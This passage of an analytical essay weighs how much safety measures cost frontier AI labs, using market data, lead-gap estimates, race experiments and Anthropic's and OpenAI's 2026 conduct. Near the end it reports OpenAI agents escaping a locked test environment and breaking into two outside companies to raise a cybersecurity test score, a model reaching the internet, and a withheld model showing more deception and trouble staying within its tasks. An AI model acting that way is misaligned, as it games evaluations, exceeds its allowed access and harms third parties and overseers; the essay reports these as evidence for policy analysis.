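| All capability research stops for a month just before the finish | 47 percent, then zero for a month | 29 days |

The early pause delays the lab less because the lab has fewer chips then, as long as its new data centres still open on schedule. Even the longest delay from the classifiers, 1.7 months, would lower the chance of winning the prize only from 33 to about 31 percent in Gan's main version.

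Holding back a finished model for a month of testing delays its release, but it need not delay the next model if research continues. The lab loses a month of sales, which may be serious if a rival releases something better in the meantime.

Losses of capability are harder to convert into time, because the conversion depends on how quickly the lab can improve its models. In Huang and colleagues' main experiment, reasoning training raised average accuracy by 22.6 points. If a lab needs six months for a gain of that size, SafeChain's loss of 7.1 points would equal just under two months of progress, and DirectRefusal's loss of 30.9 points more than eight. The DeepSeek model's science score had risen by 15.2 points. If that gain also took six months, the one-point loss from SafeChain would equal about 12 days. These conversions are rough because the last few points on a test are usually harder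 to gain than the first.

On this evidence, the safety tax is small for well-designed classifiers and for a moderate increase in safety research. It can also be small for safety training if the lab chooses its examples well. A lab could fall months behind if it stops research late in the race, slows down every experiment, or discovers that a new model is unsafe and has no quick way to fix it. The length of that last delay can't be estimated in advance.

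### What buyers can see

A safer model may also sell better, and it would need to sell only slightly better to pay for the cheapest measures. If revenue pays for half of a lab's compute and no customers leave, the lab could cover the 1 percent cost of classifiers by raising prices 1 percent. It would need to raise prices 6 percent to double safety research from 6 to 12 percent of research and development, and 19 percent to bring that share to 25 percent.

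Anthropic's leaders say that customers do value this work. In an interview for *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025), Dario Amodei described "synergies" between safety and what companies want to buy. A business does not want its chatbot to reveal company secrets or produce hate speech, so it has reason to prefer a model that is hard to manipulate. A Salesforce executive told Kahn that customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed Salesforce to work more closely with Anthropic because they thought Anthropic's model was more secure.

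Market share figures fit this account but do not prove it. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, published a survey that gave the company about a third of the business market, against 25 percent for OpenAI and about 20 percent for Google, though OpenAI disputed the numbers. A survey of market share cannot show why customers chose a supplier, and Kahn gives several other reasons for choosing Claude. The design company Figma chose it for one product because it wrote good code. Microsoft found it better with spreadsheets and presentations. Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, made it easy to use through its cloud service.

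Much of what these customers call safety is reliability. They want a model that follows instructions and rarely makes things up, and they can check both within weeks of starting to use it. Labs would work on reliability even if nobody worried about catastrophe, so its commercial success is weak evidence that a lab can afford other kinds of safety work.

Buyers respond to differences in quality they can see. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considered disappointing by the company's standards. He linked the slowdown to a period when its models were less useful in practice and to a strong rival model from OpenAI. Customers who leave over a modest difference in usefulness may not accept a large loss of capability in exchange for safety. Kahn found that most businesses would pay more for even slightly better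 accuracy on essential tasks, but thought this could change as models became more alike.

The same quarter offers a weak test of whether safety incidents drive customers away. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledged a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and warned that OpenAI's next model might have critical cyberattack abilities. Yet Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI in those months, by Mowshowitz's account. This suggests that the incident had a small effect on sales compared with having a better model. It doesn't show that incidents have no effect, since customers may have cared about this one and still preferred OpenAI's products.

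### What buyers cannot see

Protection against catastrophe is much harder to sell. A customer cannot observe whether a lab has lowered the chance of a disaster from 1 percent to half a percent a year. Even a customer who could observe this would have little reason to pay for most of the benefit.

Suppose a disaster would cost society $1 trillion, including $100,000 for one customer. Halving a 1 percent yearly risk of that disaster would be worth $5 billion a year to society but only $500 to the customer, who would be just as safe buying a cheaper model elsewhere while others paid for the precautions. Now suppose an AI agent has a 2 percent chance each year of destroying $1 million of the customer's own data. Halving that risk would be worth $10,000 a year to the customer, who would get the benefit only by buying the safer agent.

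Outside ratings could help with the first problem, that buyers cannot see the risk. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. In its ranking, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. A bank or hospital could use such a rating to choose a supplier, but it would still have no reason to pay for the protection that everyone else receives.

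Insurance might solve the second problem by making the lab pay for the risk it creates. If insurers charged careless labs more, safety work would lower a lab's costs even when customers ignored it. This could work for ordinary accidents. But Anthropic warns in the prospectus for its public share offering that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole industry, could cover the harm from the largest ones (reported in Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). An insurer that can pay only a small part of the damage has little reason to charge a lab for the rest.

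Some buyers also want fewer restrictions. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually reversed their bans on military uses, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic kept some limits and refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing. Nolan reports that the prospectus warns the dispute could also lead customers outside the government to delay or cancel purchases.

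## How long a lead lasts and whether it widens: evidence from the AI market

A lab that falls a month behind for the sake of safety loses little if it can catch up. That depends on the net feedback, φ, which is negative when gaps between developers tend to close. Nobody has measured φ, but there is evidence on its components: how far apart developers are, who pays for their compute, and how much AI speeds up their research.

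### Gaps between the leading labs

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both released models that scored above 155. Google followed two weeks later and Meta on 8 April, so four companies reached this level within nine weeks.

The lab with the top score also kept changing. Google took the lead from OpenAI in November 2025, OpenAI regained it in December, Google took it again in February and OpenAI regained it in March. If small leads tended to grow quickly, the first lab to pull ahead should have stayed ahead. But in each of the last three changes, the new leader was ahead by only about one point, and Epoch AI's margin of error for a typical score is about ten points wide. So the data are better evidence that no lab got far ahead than that the labs really overtook each other.

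Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes the leading models as "nearly indistinguishable", but also warns that benchmarks are saturating. When several models answer almost every question correctly, their scores bunch together even if one model is much better at harder work.

Google's experience in 2026 is the closest thing to a test of what happens when a lab falls behind. For more than seven months, it released no model above its cheaper Flash class. By September, its best Flash model was 12 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index run by a company that compares AI models. Google then closed the whole gap with one release, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

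This is evidence against the idea that a lab several months behind cannot recover. However, Google could draw on the income of one of the world's largest companies. Release dates are also a poor guide to what a lab has developed internally, so Google may never have been as far behind as its products were.

### Followers with less compute

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models for years. The lag has been fairly stable, but its size depends on the test. The table uses three sources: Epoch AI's index, the shorter studies collected in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks.

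| Test | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index, October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI's index, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cyber capabilities, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| Eight benchmarks with private questions | 8 to 10 months |

The lag is longer on private benchmarks, where a developer cannot tune its model to the questions, so public scores probably make followers look closer than they are. The same analysis found that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model.

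A constant lag in months can also hide a growing gap in capability. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the previous two, so a four-month lag now covers nearly twice as much progress. A lag also measures only how long it took to match an earlier model. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that in June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model was nine points higher on the same index, and the lag could not yet show how long GLM's makers would take to gain those nine points.

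The value of φ implied by the lag depends on how fast the followers would move without any help from the leaders. Suppose they would be a third slower than the leaders, losing a month every quarter. If φ were zero, their lag would then have grown by more than two months over about seven months. It grew by only one, from three months to four, which implies a φ of about −0.17. If the followers would be only a tenth slower, the same data imply a φ of about +0.04.

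The first assumption seems closer to the truth, because these developers manage with much less compute. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored within two points of OpenAI's GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5 came out. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about a tenth as much training compute. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, though, and Anthropic's chief science officer says that public estimates for his company's models have usually been too high (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). If the same is true of GPT-5, Moonshot's compute disadvantage was smaller than it appears.

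### Copying, hiring and secrecy

One way for a follower to catch up is distillation, training its model on the answers of a stronger one. This gives the follower examples of good work without it having to discover how to produce them. The lag figures cannot show how much distillation contributes, because they also reflect published research, staff moves and the followers' own discoveries.

Distillation is probably less useful to a frontier lab that has held back for safety than to the makers of open models, because such a lab has less left to copy. A careful lab may also be unwilling to break a rival's terms of service by distilling its models.

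Staff who change labs also take knowledge with them, but they can take it to the lab that is already ahead. Turing Post reports that Google moved John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-folding system AlphaFold, onto a team trying to catch up in coding. Within months he left for Anthropic, and two colleagues went with him. If researchers prefer to work at the leading lab, hiring widens its lead. A restrained lab might still attract researchers because of its caution, but if it keeps losing staff, it would have less to gain from the knowledge that new hires bring.

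Labs also try to keep their discoveries from each other. When the evaluator METR examined Anthropic's research in autumn 2026, the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). If the secrecy works, followers will take longer to catch up than they did in the past.

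### Who pays for the compute

Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes a flywheel in which revenue buys compute and compute brings in more revenue. This loop widens a gap between labs faster when customers pay for a larger share of a lab's compute.

Gan estimates from Anthropic's 2026 registration statement that at most 38 percent of the company's compute spending served paying customers in 2025, and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. At least 73 percent of the spending in those six months therefore went to research, model development, internal use and free users.

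These figures cover how Anthropic uses compute, but not who pays for it. Suppose a lab spends 100 on compute, of which 27 serves paying customers. If those customers pay 27, investors fund all of the research. If they pay 100, they fund the research too. By the earlier estimate, which assumed that a month's delay costs 10 percent of revenue, the loop adds 15 percent a quarter to a gap if revenue pays for all the compute, and almost nothing if it covers only the cost of serving customers.

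The high research share gives the loop a lot of research spending to act on, which suggests a larger φ. But a lab that spends so much on research may rely heavily on investors, which suggests a smaller φ.

Two other statements in the filing, both of which Gan cites, suggest that lost sales would take some time to harm research. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", so if some customers left, it could use the chips that had served them for research until it had to pay for that compute. It also says that demand for compute has historically exceeded its capacity. A lab with more demand than it can serve may be able to replace the customers it loses after a short delay.

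Outside money also pays for compute. Epoch AI attributes the fast growth of compute at OpenAI and Anthropic to both revenue and funding. The labs inside Google and Meta can rely on their parent companies, so a bad year for their models need not reduce their compute.

The same analysis suggests that the loop could strengthen. OpenAI used about 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half, so a growing lab can still take chips from the rest of the economy. Once the leading labs hold most of the world's supply, each will have to outbid the others to grow, and any capacity a restrained lab gives up is more likely to go to a rival.

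How much this matters depends on how much progress comes from compute. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have contributed more than extra compute to recent growth in capability. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations each. If most progress comes from algorithms, a lab that has fallen behind should find it easier to catch up, because it can copy a rival's better algorithm once it learns of it but cannot copy a data centre.

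But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a lab with more chips can run more experiments. Kaplan's evidence weakens the claim that the lab with the biggest training run must win, but it does not show that a lab with less money for research can keep up.

### When AI does the research

AI that speeds up AI research could change φ more than anything else, but it won't necessarily do so, because a follower gets the same help once its own models reach the same level.

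Suppose labs A and B each make one unit of progress a month, with B three months behind. A lab's research speed doubles once its model passes a certain level. A passes it first and works at double speed for three months before B does. The gap grows from three units to six, but B still reaches every level three months after A.

If A sells the model that doubled its speed, B can use it at once. The gap stays at three units, which is only six weeks at the new speed. Some Google DeepMind employees may already use Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, according to a report cited in The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. If A instead keeps its best research model to itself, B can't speed up this way.

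The gap in months can start to widen when the larger gap in capability affects the other forces. In the earlier example, copying closed 20 percent of a gap each quarter while lost revenue widened it by 8 percent, so φ was −0.12. Now suppose that each month of lag covers twice as much capability and therefore loses the follower twice as many customers. Lost revenue would widen the gap by about 16 percent a quarter. If greater secrecy also halved what the follower could copy, φ would be about +0.06, so the gap would grow instead of closing.

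In 2026, two labs gave different accounts of whether AI was already speeding up their own progress. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models and is one of the measures the company proposed for tracking the pace of AI development.

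METR's staff then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

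METR thought AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

Google made a more modest claim in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), where a heading reads "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Google attributed Argon's unusually high score to more compute and investment in the organisation.

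If the difference in pace between the labs were real and lasted, a gap would soon appear. If two labs start level and one doubles its pace while the other's stays the same, after a year the slower lab reaches the level the faster one passed six months earlier. If the faster lab works at only 1.4 times the old pace, the lag is about three and a half months. A restrained lab that was slow to automate its research could fall this far behind even if its safety work used no compute.

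The two reports may also differ because they measure different things. METR relied mainly on benchmarks with clear answers, while Google considered the whole research process, including steps that people still do. If people must still check the results, AI can write code several times faster without speeding up the whole process much. The Decoder reports that human code review had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

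Outsiders are unlikely to be able to resolve this from what the labs publish. In August, Anthropic's public risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version said the true figure was plausibly above two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators (Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) said that models from July had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

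*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence is not good enough to forecast where automated research is heading. An extreme acceleration may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out. A lab considering restraint therefore has to allow for the possibility that its rivals are about to speed up.

### How quickly customers switch

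How much money a lab loses by falling behind depends on how readily its customers switch suppliers. If they switch as soon as another model is better, even a short delay is costly, but the lab can also win them back easily.

The labs' relative revenues have changed quickly. Todd found that OpenAI's revenue was growing three to four times a year and Anthropic's about ten times. At those rates, a company with a quarter of its rival's revenue would catch up in about 16 months. OpenAI's early lead in customers did not lock in the market, and a restrained lab that later produced a better model might grow in the same way. But the figures do not show how many customers switched, since most of the growth could have come from new customers or from existing ones using more.

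Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 gives a rough idea of how much revenue a developer loses when it slips. Its revenue had been growing tenfold a year, or 78 percent a quarter. It grew 45 percent in the third quarter, when, by Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic's models became less useful and OpenAI offered strong competition. That left revenue about 18 percent below the old trend. If the slip was equivalent to two or three months of progress, and rivals' revenue was unaffected, the implied contest sensitivity is about 0.07 to 0.10 per month, a range that includes the 0.075 Gan uses.

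That agreement could easily be a coincidence. Nobody knows how many months the slip amounted to, and growth of ten times a year had to slow eventually. The prize in Gan's model also goes to whichever lab leads the market at the end, so one quarter's revenue does not measure it. The figures are more useful as evidence against extreme views. Anthropic's customers did not ignore the slip, if Mowshowitz is right about the cause, but not enough of them left to shrink the company.

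Customers now have more alternatives. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work in early 2025. By August 2026, they write, open models could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had taken Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion. A lab that falls behind now risks losing customers to better closed models and to cheaper open ones.

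Price cuts can slow the loss of customers. Google launched Argon at half its standard price, which made it 40 percent cheaper per task than GPT-6 Astra at the same overall score. A restrained lab could use a discount to keep customers through a delay, if it could afford to. Gan cites an estimate that AI use rises slightly more than in proportion when the price falls, so the discount might not reduce revenue. The lab would still need more chips to serve the extra use. The estimate also covers only the short run, and it measures total AI use, which is little guide to how readily customers change suppliers.

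### The likely sign of net feedback

The evidence suggests φ is slightly negative at present, perhaps −0.1 a quarter. Followers with much less compute have stayed within months of the frontier, and Google recovered from a long gap between its larger models. This is hard to explain unless copying and independent discovery close a substantial part of each gap, perhaps a fifth per quarter. Lost revenue probably offsets about half of this catch-up for a lab funded mainly by sales, and less for one with a rich parent company or patient investors.

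A range from −0.3 to +0.1 is reasonable. Within that range, a lab that runs a sixth slower than its rivals would be 1.3 to 2.3 months behind after one year, and from less than two to almost eleven months behind after three years.

Because φ is probably close to zero, modest changes could reverse its sign. The most worrying change would be a leader using a much stronger model for its own research while selling only weaker ones. Rivals could then neither rent the stronger model nor copy its answers, and outsiders could not judge the leader's advantage by comparing released models. A chip shortage would add to the danger by forcing labs to bid against each other. Investors would also add to it if they moved their money to the leader at the first sign of delay.

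Spillovers could also grow stronger. A follower has time to catch up if human review limits the leader's speed, and has more to build on if open models keep improving. Evaluators with access to several labs could compare when each lab's unreleased models reach the same level. If those dates grew further apart while the released models stayed close, φ would probably have turned positive.

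## How rivals respond: experiments and the labs' own record

How far a restrained lab falls behind also depends on how its rivals respond when they see it slow down. In theoretical models, they may speed up, carry on as before or slow down too. In Gan's model, labs slow down slightly if the prize is large and speed up if it is small. In Fudenberg and Koh's, firms may match a rival's restraint or ignore it, depending on what they expect and how soon they notice. Experiments and AI labs' conduct since 2023 give some evidence about which response is most likely.

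### Developers that copy success

Most race models assume that each developer works out its best response. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) assumed instead that developers copy whoever is doing well. They used evolutionary game theory, which tracks how strategies spread through a population.

Two players race through a number of development rounds, W. In each round, a player chooses SAFE or UNSAFE:

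- SAFE moves the player forward at speed 1 and costs c.
- UNSAFE moves it at a higher speed, s, and costs nothing. But a player that always chooses UNSAFE has a probability p of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. Choosing UNSAFE half the time halves that risk.

The players share a small income, b, in every round, and the first to finish wins a large prize, B. Outsiders may also find out that a player is being unsafe, in which case that player earns nothing in that round.

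In the main example, the prize is 10,000, the race takes 100 rounds at safe speed, and s is 1.5. The table shows each player's expected prize money per round, excluding ordinary income, which is never more than 4 a round.

| | 20 percent risk | 60 percent risk | 90 percent risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both play safe | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Unsafe against a safe rival | 120 | 60 | 15 |
| Both play unsafe | 60 | 30 | 7.5 |
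| Safe against an unsafe rival | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 20 percent risk, the players earn more if both are unsafe than if both are safe. At 60 percent, they would earn more if both were safe, but unsafe play still spreads. This is because players tend to copy the strategy that earns more against an even mix of safe and unsafe opponents, and unsafe play averages 45 while safe play averages 25. At 90 percent, unsafe play averages about 11 and safe play 25, so safe play spreads.

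The dilemma therefore lies between two levels of risk:

1 − 1/s < p < 1 − 1/(3s)

When s is 1.5, the range is 33 to 78 percent. Adding competitors raises the upper limit until safe play cannot spread at any level of risk, because one unsafe player is enough to win the race.

Even at high risk, safe play survives only when other players are safe too. A safe player facing an unsafe one gets none of the prize at any level of risk. Han and colleagues also included a conditional strategy, which starts safe and then copies the opponent's last move. In a short race against an unsafe rival, a player using this strategy does no better than one who always plays safe, because it never catches up after its one slow round.

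The result changes if the race is very long. With a million rounds instead of 100, the prize adds almost nothing to each round's earnings, so which strategy does better depends on ordinary income. Suppose b is 4, c is 1, the risk is 60 percent, and an unsafe player has a 10 percent chance per round of being found out. A safe player facing an unsafe one then earns 0.84 a round, and would earn 0.79 if it became unsafe too. It does better by staying safe alone because it still has a business, which is much the same reason Gan's restrained lab survives.

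Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking in long races, because players may be too cautious to maximize their joint earnings. That advice doesn't account for harm to the public. Their main model also assumes that only the unsafe player suffers the setback, although they report that the limits for short races stay the same if all the racers share it.

Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, let players compete only with their neighbours in a network. Unsafe play became much rarer when a few players had many connections and most had few. A regular grid, where everyone had the same number of neighbours, made almost no difference. This suggests that a prominent developer could spread safe practices widely. But the leading AI labs nearly all compete with one another, which is closer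 to the original model, where every player competes with every other.

### Whether followers give up

Economists have tested some of the older race theories by paying people to play race games. Harris and Vickers predicted that a leader tries harder than a follower and that both try harder as the gap closes. Zizzo (2001), in *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment*, found limited support for these predictions. Leaders did not invest more than followers, except perhaps followers that were far behind, and the race did not approach a monopoly as the gap widened. Level players invested more near the finish, but this may have been only because players generally invested more when they had made more progress.

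In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) got a result closer to theory. Their game adds spillovers to the model by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues. In each period, two players choose no, low or high effort, and if both make an effort, each gains an extra point of knowledge. In theory, two tied players should both choose high effort, and a player two or more points behind should quit.

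Players in the experiment tried hardest when they were level and least when behind, and those who started behind won less often. They also wasted some effort in unequal races, where the theory predicts no waste. A spillover in one round led players to invest more in the next, which suggests that a follower is more likely to stay in the race if it can learn from the leader.

Chance may explain why Zizzo's followers stayed in the race better. Progress in his game was partly random, so a follower could get lucky, whereas effort in Kassab and Xie's game always produced a known amount of progress. But luck does not always keep a race open. *Understanding perpetual R&D races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2010) also included uncertainty, along with a series of prizes, and most of its races tended towards an entrenched leader.

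Kassab and Xie describe another experiment, by Silipo, in which players could cooperate or work independently. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate, but they stopped cooperating as they approached the finish. This should concern labs that hope to coordinate their pace, since the most dangerous models would probably come late in the race.

### A race with a safety choice

Players in those experiments could hold back only by making less effort, and nobody risked an accident. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, added a choice between safety and speed. Of the 471 people they recruited online, 340 finished the experiment. Each played a company racing against one other person.

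A Safe choice moved a player forward one step and an Unsafe choice one and a half steps. Unsafe also paid more in that round, whatever the opponent did. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after each round from the fifth on. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, but might then lose everything. The chance of this setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. A player who finished second faced no such risk.

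This game severely penalizes restraint. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, two players who always choose Safe can each expect 59 points. If one chooses Unsafe once and the other keeps choosing Safe, the first player wins by half a step, faces only a 10 percent chance of losing everything, and can expect about 99 points. A real lab with a slight lead could not be so sure of taking the whole market.

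Even so, people often chose Safe. They chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time in the first five rounds.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their general willingness to gamble did not predict their choices. The researchers later added a version with a maximum risk of 10 percent. Their regressions and effect sizes point to somewhat more Unsafe play in that version, although one caption in the paper states the reverse.

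The results also count against a strict version of the evolutionary model, in which players reliably copy the more successful strategy. That version predicts about 98 percent Unsafe play when the maximum risk is 60 percent, and only 2 percent when it is 90 percent. To fit the model to what people did, Fernández Domingos and Han had to assume that players hardly responded to differences in payoff.

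The opponent's previous move was a better predictor. In the main analysis, a player with an even chance of choosing Unsafe after the opponent chose Safe would have had about a 65 percent chance after the opponent chose Unsafe. But some pairs may have been more reckless than others from the start. In an analysis that allowed for differences between pairs, the chance was about 57 percent instead of 65, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

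The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step behind made a player more likely to choose Unsafe. But this result was only just significant, and it lost significance when the analysis left out each player's first move. After a round in which only the player in question had chosen Unsafe, each step behind made that player slightly less likely to choose it again. An analysis that did not separate these situations found no clear effect of position.

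These later findings were exploratory, and they cannot establish cause because each choice depends on everything before it. They do suggest that a rival is more likely to match a lab's behaviour than to exploit its restraint. That would help a lab that holds back while its rivals are also careful more than one that holds back while they race, because the second lab would have to keep accepting losses until its rivals changed course.

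### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the two-player game to seven AI models and collected 60 sets of choices from each. In the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73 and 83 percent for the three Gemini models.

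Although the averages were similar, individual people ranged from almost always Safe to almost always Unsafe, while most of the models stayed within a narrow range. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. People's choices changed much less with the maximum risk.

The models' choices also depended heavily on the instructions. Describing the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks changed the Unsafe rate by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among human participants, their own willingness to take risks had made almost no difference.

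A model can choose a move without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent. The seven models may have understood the game better, but the result is a reason not to treat any model's choices as deliberate strategy.

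None of these experiments can show how much market share a careful lab would lose. The players were strangers, the games were short, and everyone could see exactly how far ahead they were. Players had no investors or staff and could not negotiate. In Fernández Domingos and Han's game, an accident harmed only the player who took the risk, so players had no reason to fear a reckless rival's accident. The human experiments are more useful as a check on theories that assume perfect calculation. People cooperated more than such theories predict, and changed their behaviour less when the payoffs changed.

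### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is the longest-running example of unilateral restraint among the leading labs. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

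In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter protections, called ASL-3, to some of its models. These protections, which include the classifiers that screen conversations, are meant mainly to stop people with modest resources from getting help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) says it was able to do this alone "at reasonable costs", which fits the low measured cost of its latest classifiers.

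Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months of the first version of its own, and that some companies later introduced their own classifiers against biological weapons. It credits its policy with encouraging these steps. The timing is consistent with this, but all three companies faced the same public concern about AI in 2023, so the other two might have acted anyway. The measures that rivals adopted also cost little, so their response does not show whether they would match an expensive delay.

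In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause regardless of what other developers did. Its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

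The policy says this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic was therefore acting on a prediction about its rivals, and its old promise never led to a long pause that would have tested that prediction.

Anthropic gave other reasons for the change. Tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened the public case for action, and the political climate had turned against regulation. A single company might also be unable to provide some of the protections that stronger models need. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. This last reason would apply even if Anthropic had no competitors.

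Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Readers disagree about how firm Anthropic's earlier promise was. In a forum discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter argued that it would be odd to read the company's earlier statements as a promise to delay only if other groups did, while another pointed to escape clauses.

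The February version replaced the promise with commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If all competitors with similarly capable models have strong protections, Anthropic will match them, and delay if necessary.
- If a competitor introduces a better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

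The first commitment resembles Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, in which a leader waits for its rival to catch up. Anthropic gives up little by making this commitment, because it can stop waiting when the lead is gone. But the commitment may rarely apply, because no lab can have clear evidence of a large lead when the leading labs are as close together as they were in early 2026.

The second commitment is a form of conditional safety, but one careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from it. Anthropic also admits in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds. A rival therefore cannot count on Anthropic to match its restraint, which weakens the incentive the commitments were supposed to create. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

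### OpenAI's pauses and its withheld model

OpenAI went further in 2026 and paused some of its work. In July, it revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Axios reports that Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training. In August, the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

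These pauses probably set OpenAI back only slightly. Under Gan's assumptions, an 11-day delay would lower a lab's chance of winning the prize from 33.3 to about 32.7 percent in a race among three evenly matched labs. If the August pause had also stopped all research for two weeks, the chance would fall to about 32 percent.

The pauses are weak evidence of how rivals respond. A competitor would struggle to change its plans in 11 days, and one that kept to its schedule may not have noticed the pause in time or cared about it. OpenAI also had a private reason to stop, because another escape could have led to lawsuits and driven away customers. Its rivals had no such reason unless they feared the same fault in their own systems.

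Withholding the model is a better test, because it delayed a product. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had abandoned the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, showing more deception and more trouble staying within its assigned tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

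OpenAI therefore lost perhaps a month or two of sales from an improved model. The delay came at a bad time, because Google caught up with the older GPT-6 Astra that autumn. But Google must have started training its new model well before it could have known about OpenAI's decision, and would probably have released it anyway. Google seems to have carried on as before, as one would expect when a competitor's restraint is brief and unannounced.

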